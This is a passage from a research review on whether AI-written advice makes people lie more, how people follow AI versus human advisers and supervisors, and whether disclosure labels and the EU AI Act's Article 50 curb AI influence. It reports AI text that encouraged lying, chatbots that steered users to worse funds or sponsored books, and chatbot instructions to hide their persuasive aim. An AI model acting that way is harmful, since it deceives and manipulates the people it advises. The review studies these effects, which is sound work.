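Advice with the same wording might not have worked, because only someone who has taken an oath also breaks a promise by lying. Zickfeld and colleagues did not test the same statements without the commitment, so their study cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of promising. A direct test would show some participants a sentence as advice and ask others to adopt the same sentence as a pledge.

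Even with a commitment, the effects were modest, with an average improvement of 0.09 standard deviations across all 21 oaths. An effect of that size in the die-roll task would lower the average report by about 0.14 points, too little for the 2023 advice experiment to detect reliably. Zickfeld and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 124 results on oaths and similar commitments, which found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.14 standard deviations after the strongest correction for selective publication.

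Pledges may achieve more where lying is common. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which people could send false messages to another player. Signing an oath to tell the truth reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. If the oath had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The oath reduced lies that benefited the sender at the other player's expense more than lies that benefited both.

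Timing is unlikely to explain why the die-roll advice failed. In the tax experiment, oaths worked slightly better immediately before people reported their income than before the sorting task, and Leib and colleagues presented their advice just before the die roll. Weak advice is a more plausible explanation, since even specialists struggle to predict which messages will work. Zickfeld and colleagues asked 34 of the scientists involved in their project to predict the results, and the scientists' predictions were almost unrelated to how the oaths ranked. The human advisers in the die-roll experiment also had to guess what would work, and GPT-J was trained on what they wrote.

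### Messages written by AI

The ChatGPT oath is direct evidence that AI-written text can make people more honest. It was a pledge to report income truthfully, and it mentioned the benefit to the Red Cross and described honesty as a foundation of trust and a fair society. Among the 921 people who received it, 22.3% under-reported their income, compared with 31.3% of those who took no oath. The share who reported no income, and so paid no tax, was 6.7% with the oath and 9.4% without it.

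The oath written by ChatGPT was one of the ten with a clear effect, but several written by people had higher compliance. Zickfeld and colleagues note that the text combined several appeals, which makes it hard to tell which mattered. Participants also had to adopt the words as their own promise, so the result does not show that ChatGPT could have persuaded them with advice.

Experiments on charitable giving give mixed evidence on whether AI can persuade people to give up money for others. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that AI-written appeals could raise more for charity than human-written ones, but warned that poorly matched personal details might make them less effective. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked 450 people to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the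 choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with one of 150 people recruited as advisers, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave.

Giving also differs from reporting honestly because participants in the lottery were free to keep the whole prize, whereas someone who misreports a die roll breaks a rule. An AI might therefore change how much people give without changing how often they lie, or the reverse.

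## Whether people follow an AI less readily than a human

Advice to lie raised the die rolls people reported by about the same amount whether an AI or a human wrote it. In other experiments, however, people complied less with unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, while in some studies of investment advice they followed the AI more.

People might follow a human more readily than an AI because they distrust machines on moral matters. This distrust also extends to matters that aren't moral. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the research, describes a study in which participants preferred a human expert's recommendations on finance and, even more strongly, on healthcare.

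Alternatively, AI might have more influence than a human adviser because its advice seems to reflect many people's opinions rather than one person's. A language model learns from the writing of many authors, so readers could take its advice to lie as a sign that lying is common or acceptable.

The source of the advice might make no difference, because people tempted to lie want an excuse and either a human or an AI can provide one. The die-roll results fit this prediction best, but they don't prove it. The averages could also be equal if some readers discounted the advice because it came from a machine and others gave it extra weight because it seemed to reflect many people's views.

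### Unethical instructions from a supervisor

The strongest evidence that people follow an AI less readily than a human comes from workplace research. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) reported four experiments with 1,701 people, who consistently complied less with the AI supervisor. The difference depended partly on people's age and on their general tendency to comply without dissent.

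Lanz and colleagues attribute the result to perceived mind, the extent to which people believe a supervisor can think, plan and feel. In their first experiment, people perceived less mind in the AI, and this was linked to their lower compliance. The second experiment varied perceived mind between two AI supervisors and the third between two human supervisors, so the evidence that people obey AI less than humans comes mainly from the first and fourth experiments.

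In the fourth, participants had money at stake, and they again complied less with the AI, so the difference is more than talk.

If people obey an AI supervisor's unethical instructions less often than a human's simply because they take the AI less seriously, they would probably also ignore its good recommendations, which makes the lower obedience less reassuring.

### Ethical recommendations from a supervisor

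Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, tested this in six experiments with nearly 1,500 people, all using imagined situations. In the first, participants imagined being junior employees and stated how many of the year's 832 weekend hours they would give to environmental volunteering. They then learned that either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300" evaluated their performance daily. This supervisor recommended 416 hours by email, or eight hours every weekend, and participants then stated a final number.

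Xu and colleagues measured compliance as the weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the supervisor's figure. The table shows the averages.

| Imagined decision | People compared | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental volunteering | 176 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walking to raise money for charity | 172 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Donating to a team member in hardship | 250 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
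| Donating after an earthquake, with the donation included in a personal evaluation | about 136 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Donating towards a colleague's child's surgery | 269 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Volunteering at a children's home | 217 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Some of the results are weak. In the first experiment, the difference was barely significant, and it fell short of the usual cutoff after Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI. The weight of advice can also be extreme when someone's first answer is close to the recommendation, and a few such answers can distort an average. For example, a person who planned 400 hours and ended at 500 would score 6.25, because they moved 100 hours when the recommendation was only 16 hours away.

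The measure also counts movement towards the boss's number when that means volunteering less, so someone who planned 600 hours and cut this to 416 would score a perfect 1. Still, the AI supervisor had less influence in all six comparisons, and that consistency is more convincing than any one of them.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will think badly of you. Participants worried less about an AI supervisor's judgement than a human's. But this accounted for only about a ninth of the difference in compliance in the hardship experiment, and roughly 40% in the surgery experiment.

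The earthquake experiment is a better test because it varied whether participants had reason to worry about being judged on their donation. Some read that the supervisor would record the donation in a personal evaluation report. Others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their work, not the donation. When the donation counted, people complied less with the AI supervisor than with the human one. When it did not, compliance was much lower overall, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and human supervisors.

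This may help explain the die-roll results. Neither GPT-J nor the human advisers could see what a reader reported, so readers had no reason to worry about what an adviser would think of them. On Xu and colleagues' account, human and AI advice should work about equally well in that case.

The same worry could affect whom people ask for advice. MIT Sloan describes research in which clients who felt ashamed of a problem, such as frivolous credit card debt, were more likely to prefer an AI assistant, even if they thought a human would be more competent. Someone wondering whether to cheat may likewise prefer to ask an AI. The experiments on compliance did not test this because the researchers chose the adviser.

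### The role of a human-like AI

If people obey an AI less because it seems to lack a mind, or because they don't care what it thinks of them, a more human-like AI should have more influence. In the children's home experiment, Xu and colleagues compared an AI supervisor called "Archie", which introduced itself in the first person, with one called "Algorithm CyBer", which was described in the third person. Compliance was 0.42 with CyBer, 0.62 with Archie and 0.72 with a human, so the more human-like presentation closed about two thirds of the gap between CyBer and the human.

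They also report that the gap disappeared among people who tend to see human qualities in objects and machines, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated gap was 0.30 among people with a low tendency to do this and 0.19 among those with a high tendency. Although 0.19 is not significantly different from zero, it is also not far from 0.30.

It is less clear which human quality matters. Lanz and colleagues emphasise perceived mind as a whole. In Xu and colleagues' hardship experiment, participants rated the human and the AI furthest apart on the ability to feel (5.75 for the human and 3.06 for the AI). Perceived ability to communicate significantly explained compliance and ability to feel did not, but the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that feeling could still play a part. The ability to feel seems to matter for investment advice. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI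 advisor as trusted* describes scenario experiments in which people listened more to a romantic partner than to a standalone AI, mainly because they felt the partner cared about them.

### Distrusting an AI and still following it

Outside the workplace studies, people often say they distrust AI advice and then follow it as much as a human's.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors*, ran four studies with 2,604 people and found that they trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Participants also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed for the best overall outcome even if that harmed some individuals, and they expected AI to reason this way. Even those who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more in future than they would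 with a human.

Those are attitudes towards an adviser. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett measured the effect of advice on people's moral judgements. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but were equally persuaded by humans and language models in everyday moral dilemmas.

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, found the same split with legal advice. Participants read about a parole decision or an insanity plea and rated their support for it from 0 to 100. They then read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor" and rated their support again. In the first study, with 196 people, the arguments moved opinions by five to nine points on average. Aydin and Malle detected no difference in how far the two advisers moved opinions, although participants approved of the AI less. Approval of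 the adviser was almost unrelated to how far a participant's opinion moved.

In a second study, 211 people each read opposing arguments about parole from a human and an AI, and again found the two about equally persuasive. On average, they rated their trust in the adviser's competence at 3.47 for the human and 3.14 for the AI. The gap was almost three times as large for moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity and benevolence. The human scored 3.48 and the AI 2.54. So people can have less moral trust in an AI than in a human and still find its argument about as persuasive.

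Aydin and Malle chose their sample size to detect a difference of at least 0.40 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues report differences of between 0.30 and 0.37 for their simpler comparisons, so Aydin and Malle could easily have missed a difference of that size.

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether people's preferences between human and AI advisers matched their behaviour when real money was at stake. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, describes their three experiments, which appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* and involved more than 1,250 people. Most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a human. They then decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

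In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations influenced people about as much as the human's. One experiment also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems sensible.

Two earlier experiments from the project, reported in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), found only a mild preference for human advisers. The experiments had 138 and 578 participants, who made a series of investments. On a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human, the average answer was about 57. A preference this mild would be unlikely to produce a large difference in behaviour, but people with strong preferences did give more weight to the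 kind of adviser they favoured.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports another set of paid experiments, in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser. Because ChatGPT and the professional each produced their own recommendations, ChatGPT's may have been better or better written. The result therefore does not show that people defer to AI because it seems to speak for many people.

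People's first reactions to AI advice may also not predict what they do once they are more familiar with it. *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes a study in which participants initially preferred ethical advice from humans but struggled to tell it from AI advice. Their aversion weakened as they saw more of what the AI wrote.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people follow AI advice less readily than human advice. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, reports that people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to follow them. For health decisions, then, people's attitudes toward AI advice may overstate how readily they act on it.

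### Possible reconciliations

The table lists the main differences between the experiments, which might explain why AI has less influence in some of them.

| Experiments | Role of the AI or human | What following involved | Money at stake | Influence of the AI compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues | Supervisor | Acting unethically | In the fourth experiment | Less |
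| Xu and colleagues | Supervisor | Giving time or money | No | Less |
| Leib and colleagues | Adviser | Lying for one's own gain | Yes | No detectable difference |
| Musso and Kappes | Adviser | Changing an investment | Yes | No detectable difference |
| *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* | Adviser | Choosing an investment | Yes | More |
| Aydin and Malle | Adviser | Changing an opinion | No | No detectable difference |

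Whether real money was at stake does not by itself explain the results. Lanz and colleagues found that people complied less with the AI than with a human even when money was at stake, and Aydin and Malle found the two equally persuasive when it wasn't. Payment may still change the size of a gap, because participants in imagined situations might exaggerate how firmly they would resist a machine.

The results correspond much more closely to whether the AI was advising people or instructing them. People can normally ignore advice without penalty. An instruction comes from someone entitled to expect obedience, and refusing it can have bad consequences. The recommendations in Xu and colleagues' experiments fall between the two. One email told employees that they were free to choose, but it came from a boss who evaluated them.

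People may treat an AI boss much like any other adviser and give extra weight only to a human boss. Across Xu and colleagues' comparisons, the average weight of a human supervisor's recommendation was about 0.75, while that of an AI supervisor was about 0.47. In Musso's investment experiments, the average weight was 0.43, with no detectable difference between human and AI advisers. Xu and colleagues attribute the high compliance with human supervisors to the supervisors' legitimate authority. The comparison between the two sets of experiments is rough because their tasks and participants differed.

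People also seem reluctant to let AI direct them. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* describes a study by Wiesenfeld and Nov on health and financial advice. Participants wanted human experts to set out the options and recommend one, but wanted AI to give only the options.

An AI's apparent lack of a mind may make people less likely to obey it but easier for it to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

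Perhaps people accept an excuse to act unethically from any source when they stand to gain, but want a better reason when someone else does. A participant who follows advice to lie about a die roll keeps the money. An employee who follows an unethical instruction may take the risk while the employer benefits, and in Xu and colleagues' scenarios the employee loses time or money by complying.

But AI can strongly influence people even when they gain nothing by following it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice between two virtual funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers with a financial incentive were significantly less effective. The participants presumably did not realise they were choosing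 badly, whereas an employee given an unethical instruction may know that it is wrong. Who gains could therefore still matter when people know an act is wrong.

Part of the disagreement may come from experiments that are too small to show whether human and AI advice are equally influential. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, AI supervisors had between 50% and 70% of the influence of human ones. The 2023 die-roll experiment was not precise enough to rule out a human advantage of that relative size.

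The difference between a supervisor and an adviser is the best supported of these explanations. But the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways, and only two of the research teams studied supervisors.

### Missing comparisons

No published experiment appears to have presented the same dishonest suggestion both as advice and as an instruction, from both a human and an AI, with money at stake. Researchers could adapt the die-roll task to do this. In one version, the adviser would not know what the participant reported, as in the existing experiments. In the other, a human or AI supervisor would see the report and control a further bonus. If authority and worry about being judged explain the results, the human should have more influence than the AI only in the second version. Researchers would need roughly 900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting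 an AI effect one third smaller than the human effect.

A similar test should vary who gains, with the money from a false report going either to the participant or to the supervisor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do what they say they would do in a scenario, but no one seems to have repeated the ethical recommendations from their study with real donations or hours of work.

The idea that AI has more influence because it seems to speak for many people also has not been tested directly. Researchers could describe the same advice to lie as one person's opinion or as a summary of what thousands of people wrote, and attribute each version to a human or an AI. If the idea is right, the summary should have more influence, and any advantage for the AI should shrink when readers believe the human also speaks for thousands.

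## Whether disclosing the AI source changes behaviour

Governments and researchers often recommend telling people when they are dealing with an AI, to limit the technology's risks. Leib and colleagues point out that this policy assumes people will then change their behaviour, but they found no sign of this in their 2023 die-roll experiment. Experiments on moral judgements, investments and political opinions have mostly produced the same result. The main exception is a 2026 experiment in which reading a chatbot's instructions before talking to it roughly halved its influence on participants.

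### The die-roll test

In half of the groups that read advice, participants knew its source. Those given AI advice were told that an algorithm had written it after learning from more than 500 million pages of English text and then from other participants' advice. People who knew that GPT-J had written their advice to lie reported an average of 4.61, compared with 4.59 (rounded to 4.60 in the earlier table) among those who did not know.

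People could not tell from the advice alone whether a human or an AI had written it. After reporting their roll, the 803 people who had not been told the source guessed which it was. Twenty of them, drawn at random, could earn £1 for a correct guess. 401 people guessed correctly, about what chance would produce. Disclosure therefore gave people new information, but those who were told the source behaved the same way as those who were not.

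However, Leib and colleagues told the group without disclosure that there was a 50% chance of an AI author, because they expected people who were told nothing to assume a human author. The experiment therefore compares people who knew the source with people who were unsure of it. Outside the laboratory, someone reading an unlabelled text may never suspect an AI, so a label would change their belief more. If the influence of advice falls steadily as an AI author seems more likely, going from a 50% chance to certainty would show only half of the label's effect on someone who had assumed a human author.

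Readers who knew their advice came from AI averaged 4.61, while those who knew theirs came from a human averaged about 4.58. But these groups read different texts. The researchers avoided deceiving participants, so they never told anyone that a person had written GPT-J's advice.

The result is also consistent with disclosure having a moderate effect. The uncertainty range for the difference between the average reports of 4.59 and 4.61 runs from −0.244 to 0.286 points. AI advice to lie raised reports by 0.61 points when readers did not know its source. Disclosure could therefore have reduced that effect by up to 40% (0.244 ÷ 0.61) or increased it by up to 47%. Researchers would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction.

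The extra groups, in which advisers and readers earned the same amount, make it look less likely that disclosure greatly reduces lying. In these groups, people with AI advice reported higher numbers when they knew its source (4.56) than when they didn't (4.26). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four or five times in 100, so this is weak evidence that disclosure increases lying.

### Disclosing what an algorithm learned from

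People can't judge much about the quality of advice just from knowing that the adviser is an AI. They might respond more to information about where the advice comes from. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Zombies in the Loop?* with three experiments on about 1,600 people, all using imagined situations.

Participants had to choose between friendship and duty. In one scenario, they were recruiters who thought a stranger was the better candidate but felt obliged to a friend. In the others, they chose whether to raid a friend's suspicious firm or a stranger's, or whether to give a friend or a stranger a place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. They then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they would favour the stranger. Krügel and colleagues counted a rating below 50 as favouring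 the friend.

Some participants read that the algorithm imitated the judgements of impartial people, others that it imitated convicted criminals, and others that nobody knew what its advice was based on. For comparison, some participants had a human adviser, who was either impartial or a convicted criminal.

| Adviser | How far the advice moved ratings (points out of 100) | Chose the friend when the adviser called it unacceptable | Chose the friend when the adviser called it acceptable |
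|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 28% | 27% |

Participants almost completely ignored advice from the human criminal, but they followed the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as an impartial person. So they used information about an adviser's character to reject advice only when the adviser was human.

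The reason is less clear. Participants may have assumed that someone had checked the algorithm before giving it to recruiters or prosecutors, since the scenario presented it as a tool for judging whether favouring a friend is ethical. Or they may not have connected the quality of an algorithm's advice with the people it learned from. Krügel and colleagues favour teaching people more about how AI works, which would help more with the second problem than the first. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers ran the groups with the human criminal after those with the algorithm instead of assigning people to both at random.

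### Naming ChatGPT

A chatbot can give reasons for its advice, unlike an algorithm that only labels a choice acceptable or unacceptable. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used real answers collected from ChatGPT two weeks after its release. They asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and its answers included arguments both for and against the sacrifice.

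Participants in the United States then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, they could divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one. In the bridge version, they could stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Before answering, each participant read one of six ChatGPT answers, three in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and three against. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others were told that the same answer came from "a moral advisor".

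In both versions, the advice moved people's judgements whether or not they knew it came from ChatGPT. In the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Krügel and colleagues conclude that disclosure made almost no difference, which fits the switch version well. In the bridge version, however, the advice seems to have had somewhat less influence when participants knew its source. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about five times in 100. That is close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance, so the result does not show that disclosure has no effect.

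The analysis also covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers had planned in advance to include only those who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. The result therefore describes people who noticed and remembered the disclosure, while a real notice would also reach many who did not. Because the researchers excluded people after they had seen the material, those who remained in each group may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

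People also underestimated how much the advice affected them. In a study by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it, while only 67% thought the same of other people. Yet the judgements participants said they would have made without advice still leaned clearly towards the advice they had read. This may help explain why disclosure does so little, since people who believe that advice had no effect on them have no reason to correct for it.

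### Disclosing a financial interest

A warning that the adviser may profit from a decision gives people a more obvious reason for caution. Greubel and colleagues tested such a warning in their fund experiment, in which a chatbot promoted one of two virtual index funds. The funds tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. One took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. Someone investing 100 units at a time would keep 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units' worth of each investment in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second, so the second was better for them however the index moved. The first was better for anyone investing 66 units or fewer at a time.

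Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors, and the rest played banks or human advisers. One group of 600 investors used a chatbot with no stated connection to anyone. Another 600 used a chatbot provided by their bank, and knew that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose.

| Advice | Share choosing the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7% |
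| Chatbot promoting the worse fund, no interest disclosed | 34.4% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund, bank's interest disclosed | 35.2% |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund, no interest disclosed | 87.2% |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% |

Greubel and colleagues predicted that the disclosure would make people more sceptical, but they found no clear difference. They could still have missed a protective effect of about nine percentage points, or roughly three tenths of the harm from the bad advice.

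However, the disclosure didn't tell investors how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it, so they knew that the bank had an interest but not whether the chatbot's recommendation served it. A warning that the bank earned more from the recommended fund might have worked better. The bank was also just another volunteer who stood to win £2.50, and some investors may have been happy to let them have it.

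### Labels and warnings on persuasive AI

Tests of AI labels on political messages are larger and more precise. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The message was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label, and the uncertainty range excludes the AI label reducing the effect by more than 1.7 points.

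Only 31% of people who saw no label believed that an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. This experiment therefore comes closer than the die-roll test to showing how a label affects readers who do not know they are reading AI text. The AI label performed 1.0 point worse than the human one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

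Chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. A prominent label before and during the conversation made no difference to support for the policy, which rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

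A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to argue for a particular position, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. Participants also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they did not simply leave early.

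A warning was less effective in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Participants chose an e-book to receive, and the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it actively promoted them, 61.2% did. When the researchers also warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

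The table compares the results. The last column gives the largest reduction in the AI's influence that is consistent with each experiment's 95% uncertainty range, assuming the influence without disclosure is known exactly.

| Disclosure | Influence without disclosure | Estimated influence with disclosure | Largest plausible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI source of advice to lie (Leib and colleagues) | 0.61 points on the die | 0.02 points more | 40% |
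| AI label on a policy message (Gallegos and colleagues) | 9.7 points of support | 0.1 points more | 18% |
| AI label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points of support | 0.1 points more | 19% |
| Bank's interest, when the chatbot promoted the worse fund (Greubel and colleagues) | 29.3 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points less | 30% |
| Sponsorship of books (Salvi and colleagues) | 34.4 percentage points | 5.7 percentage points less | 36% |
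| Chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points of support | 6.8 points less | 73% |

Labels that only identify the AI probably have little effect on opinions. The evidence on disclosing an adviser's aims is mixed. The smallest plausible reduction from showing people the chatbot's instructions is 35%, so chance is unlikely to explain why this worked so much better than the disclosure about the bank.

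This may be partly because the instructions showed exactly where the chatbot was steering people, which investors in the fund experiment never learned. But the labels on sponsored books showed this too, although book buyers had less reason to resist, since a randomly sponsored book is no worse than any other. Perhaps people reacted to the order to hide the aim, which would make almost anyone suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything together, so they cannot say which part mattered. They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

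It is unclear whether the same disclosure would protect people from advice to lie. People who discover that a campaign is manipulating their opinions have a reason to resist, but someone who stands to gain from a lie may welcome the encouragement. In the die-roll experiment, telling readers about the human advisers' bonus might have made them wary, or it might have led some to lie as a favour to the adviser.

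### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required the simplest form of disclosure since 2 August 2026. According to the wording in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

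The European Commission lists several other duties. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations that use AI must tell people when they are exposed to deepfakes, to emotion recognition or to systems that categorise them by biometric data. They must also disclose when AI has written a publication on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

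National authorities can already enforce Article 50, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). An amending law in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, but made only a narrow exception to Article 50, giving systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller businesses.

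A chatbot that encouraged someone to cheat on their taxes would have to identify itself as an AI, unless this was obvious. On the evidence so far, that would do little to reduce its influence, because most users would already know it was an AI. The duty probably doesn't cover a short text like GPT-J's advice if someone else passes it on, since the reader never interacts with the system. Providers would still have to mark their output in machine-readable form, but readers would not see the mark.

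Greubel and colleagues note that Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal whose interests it serves or what its recommendations are meant to achieve. Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would keep the AI notice and add a disclosure of purpose, modelled on the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsor. Such a disclosure depends on the company's honesty, so they also want it to be binding and open to audit.

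### The right to know

Disclosure may be worth requiring even if it never changes what people do. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) quotes the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which hold that people should always know whether they are interacting with a human or a machine. On this view, deceiving people about the source of advice wrongs them even if they would have acted the same way. Recital 27 of the AI Act, cited in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), similarly makes awareness of AI part of the definition of transparency.

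Krügel and colleagues, whose experiments are among the main evidence against relying on disclosure, agree that people should always know when they are talking to a bot. They object only to treating that knowledge as enough protection.

Disclosure can also affect decisions that these experiments did not measure. Participants in the die-roll task received advice whether they wanted it or not. Outside the laboratory, someone who distrusts AI on moral questions could see the label and ask a person instead. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, so they cannot say how many people would have refused to talk to it. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels might help people choose what to read, or might limit the spread of AI-generated material.

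Knowing who is behind a message also helps people hold someone responsible. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties against the campaign that deployed it, while those who saw only the AI label did not.

These arguments support disclosure, but not relying on it to prevent harm. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the duties in Article 50 are meant to reduce both deception and manipulation. A label can stop people being deceived about whether their adviser is human, but it does not reveal that the adviser is steering them towards a particular choice, which they rarely notice for themselves. In the bookshop experiment, only 22% of people whose chatbot was openly promoting sponsored books, without labels or a warning, said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. If people have a right to know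 that their adviser is a machine, they should arguably also have a right to know which choice it is steering them towards.

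## Why people act on advice to lie

Die-roll players already knew that the roll was private and that their pay depended on the number they reported, so advice to lie gave them almost no new information. Yet a short text advising them to lie still made them lie more, whether a person or an AI had written it.

Researchers have proposed that advice to lie may give people an excuse that protects their self-image, show them what others approve of or do, let them share responsibility with the adviser, persuade them with arguments, or relieve them of a hard choice. More than one of these explanations could be correct. The evidence best fits the excuse explanation, but no experiment appears to have isolated it in a lying task.

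### An excuse that protects self-image

Most people want the money they could get by lying, but they also want to think of themselves as honest. Research on self-serving justification suggests that they lie when they can find a reason that makes it seem acceptable. Leib and colleagues argue that advice can provide this reason, because someone who falsely reports rolling a six can attribute the lie to the adviser's suggestion.

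If advice works as an excuse, advice to lie for money should have more effect than advice to be honest, since nobody needs an excuse to be honest. The source of the advice and the quality of its reasoning should matter little. The die-roll results fit these predictions, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of advice to be honest.

An excuse should also make people feel less guilty about lying. Participants who read advice to lie rated their guilt at 11 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 for those who received no advice. They over-reported more than twice as much, so guilt rose much less than lying did. But this does not establish that the advice worked as an excuse, because guilt ratings did not closely track lying. Participants who read advice to be honest over-reported about as much as those who received no advice, yet felt only half as guilty.

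Observers also seem to accept advice as an excuse. *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions* describes experiments without AI in which people received much less punishment for a selfish choice if an adviser had recommended it, even though everyone knew the advisers had an incentive to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear. Advice seems to have made the selfish act look more necessary, but follow-up experiments found that it also made the act look more moral. There were also signs that selfish decision-makers behaved more selfishly when advisers were available.

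Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether people are punished less for selfish choices when they have received advice from an AI or a person. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. A separate group of 633 Americans judged these choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

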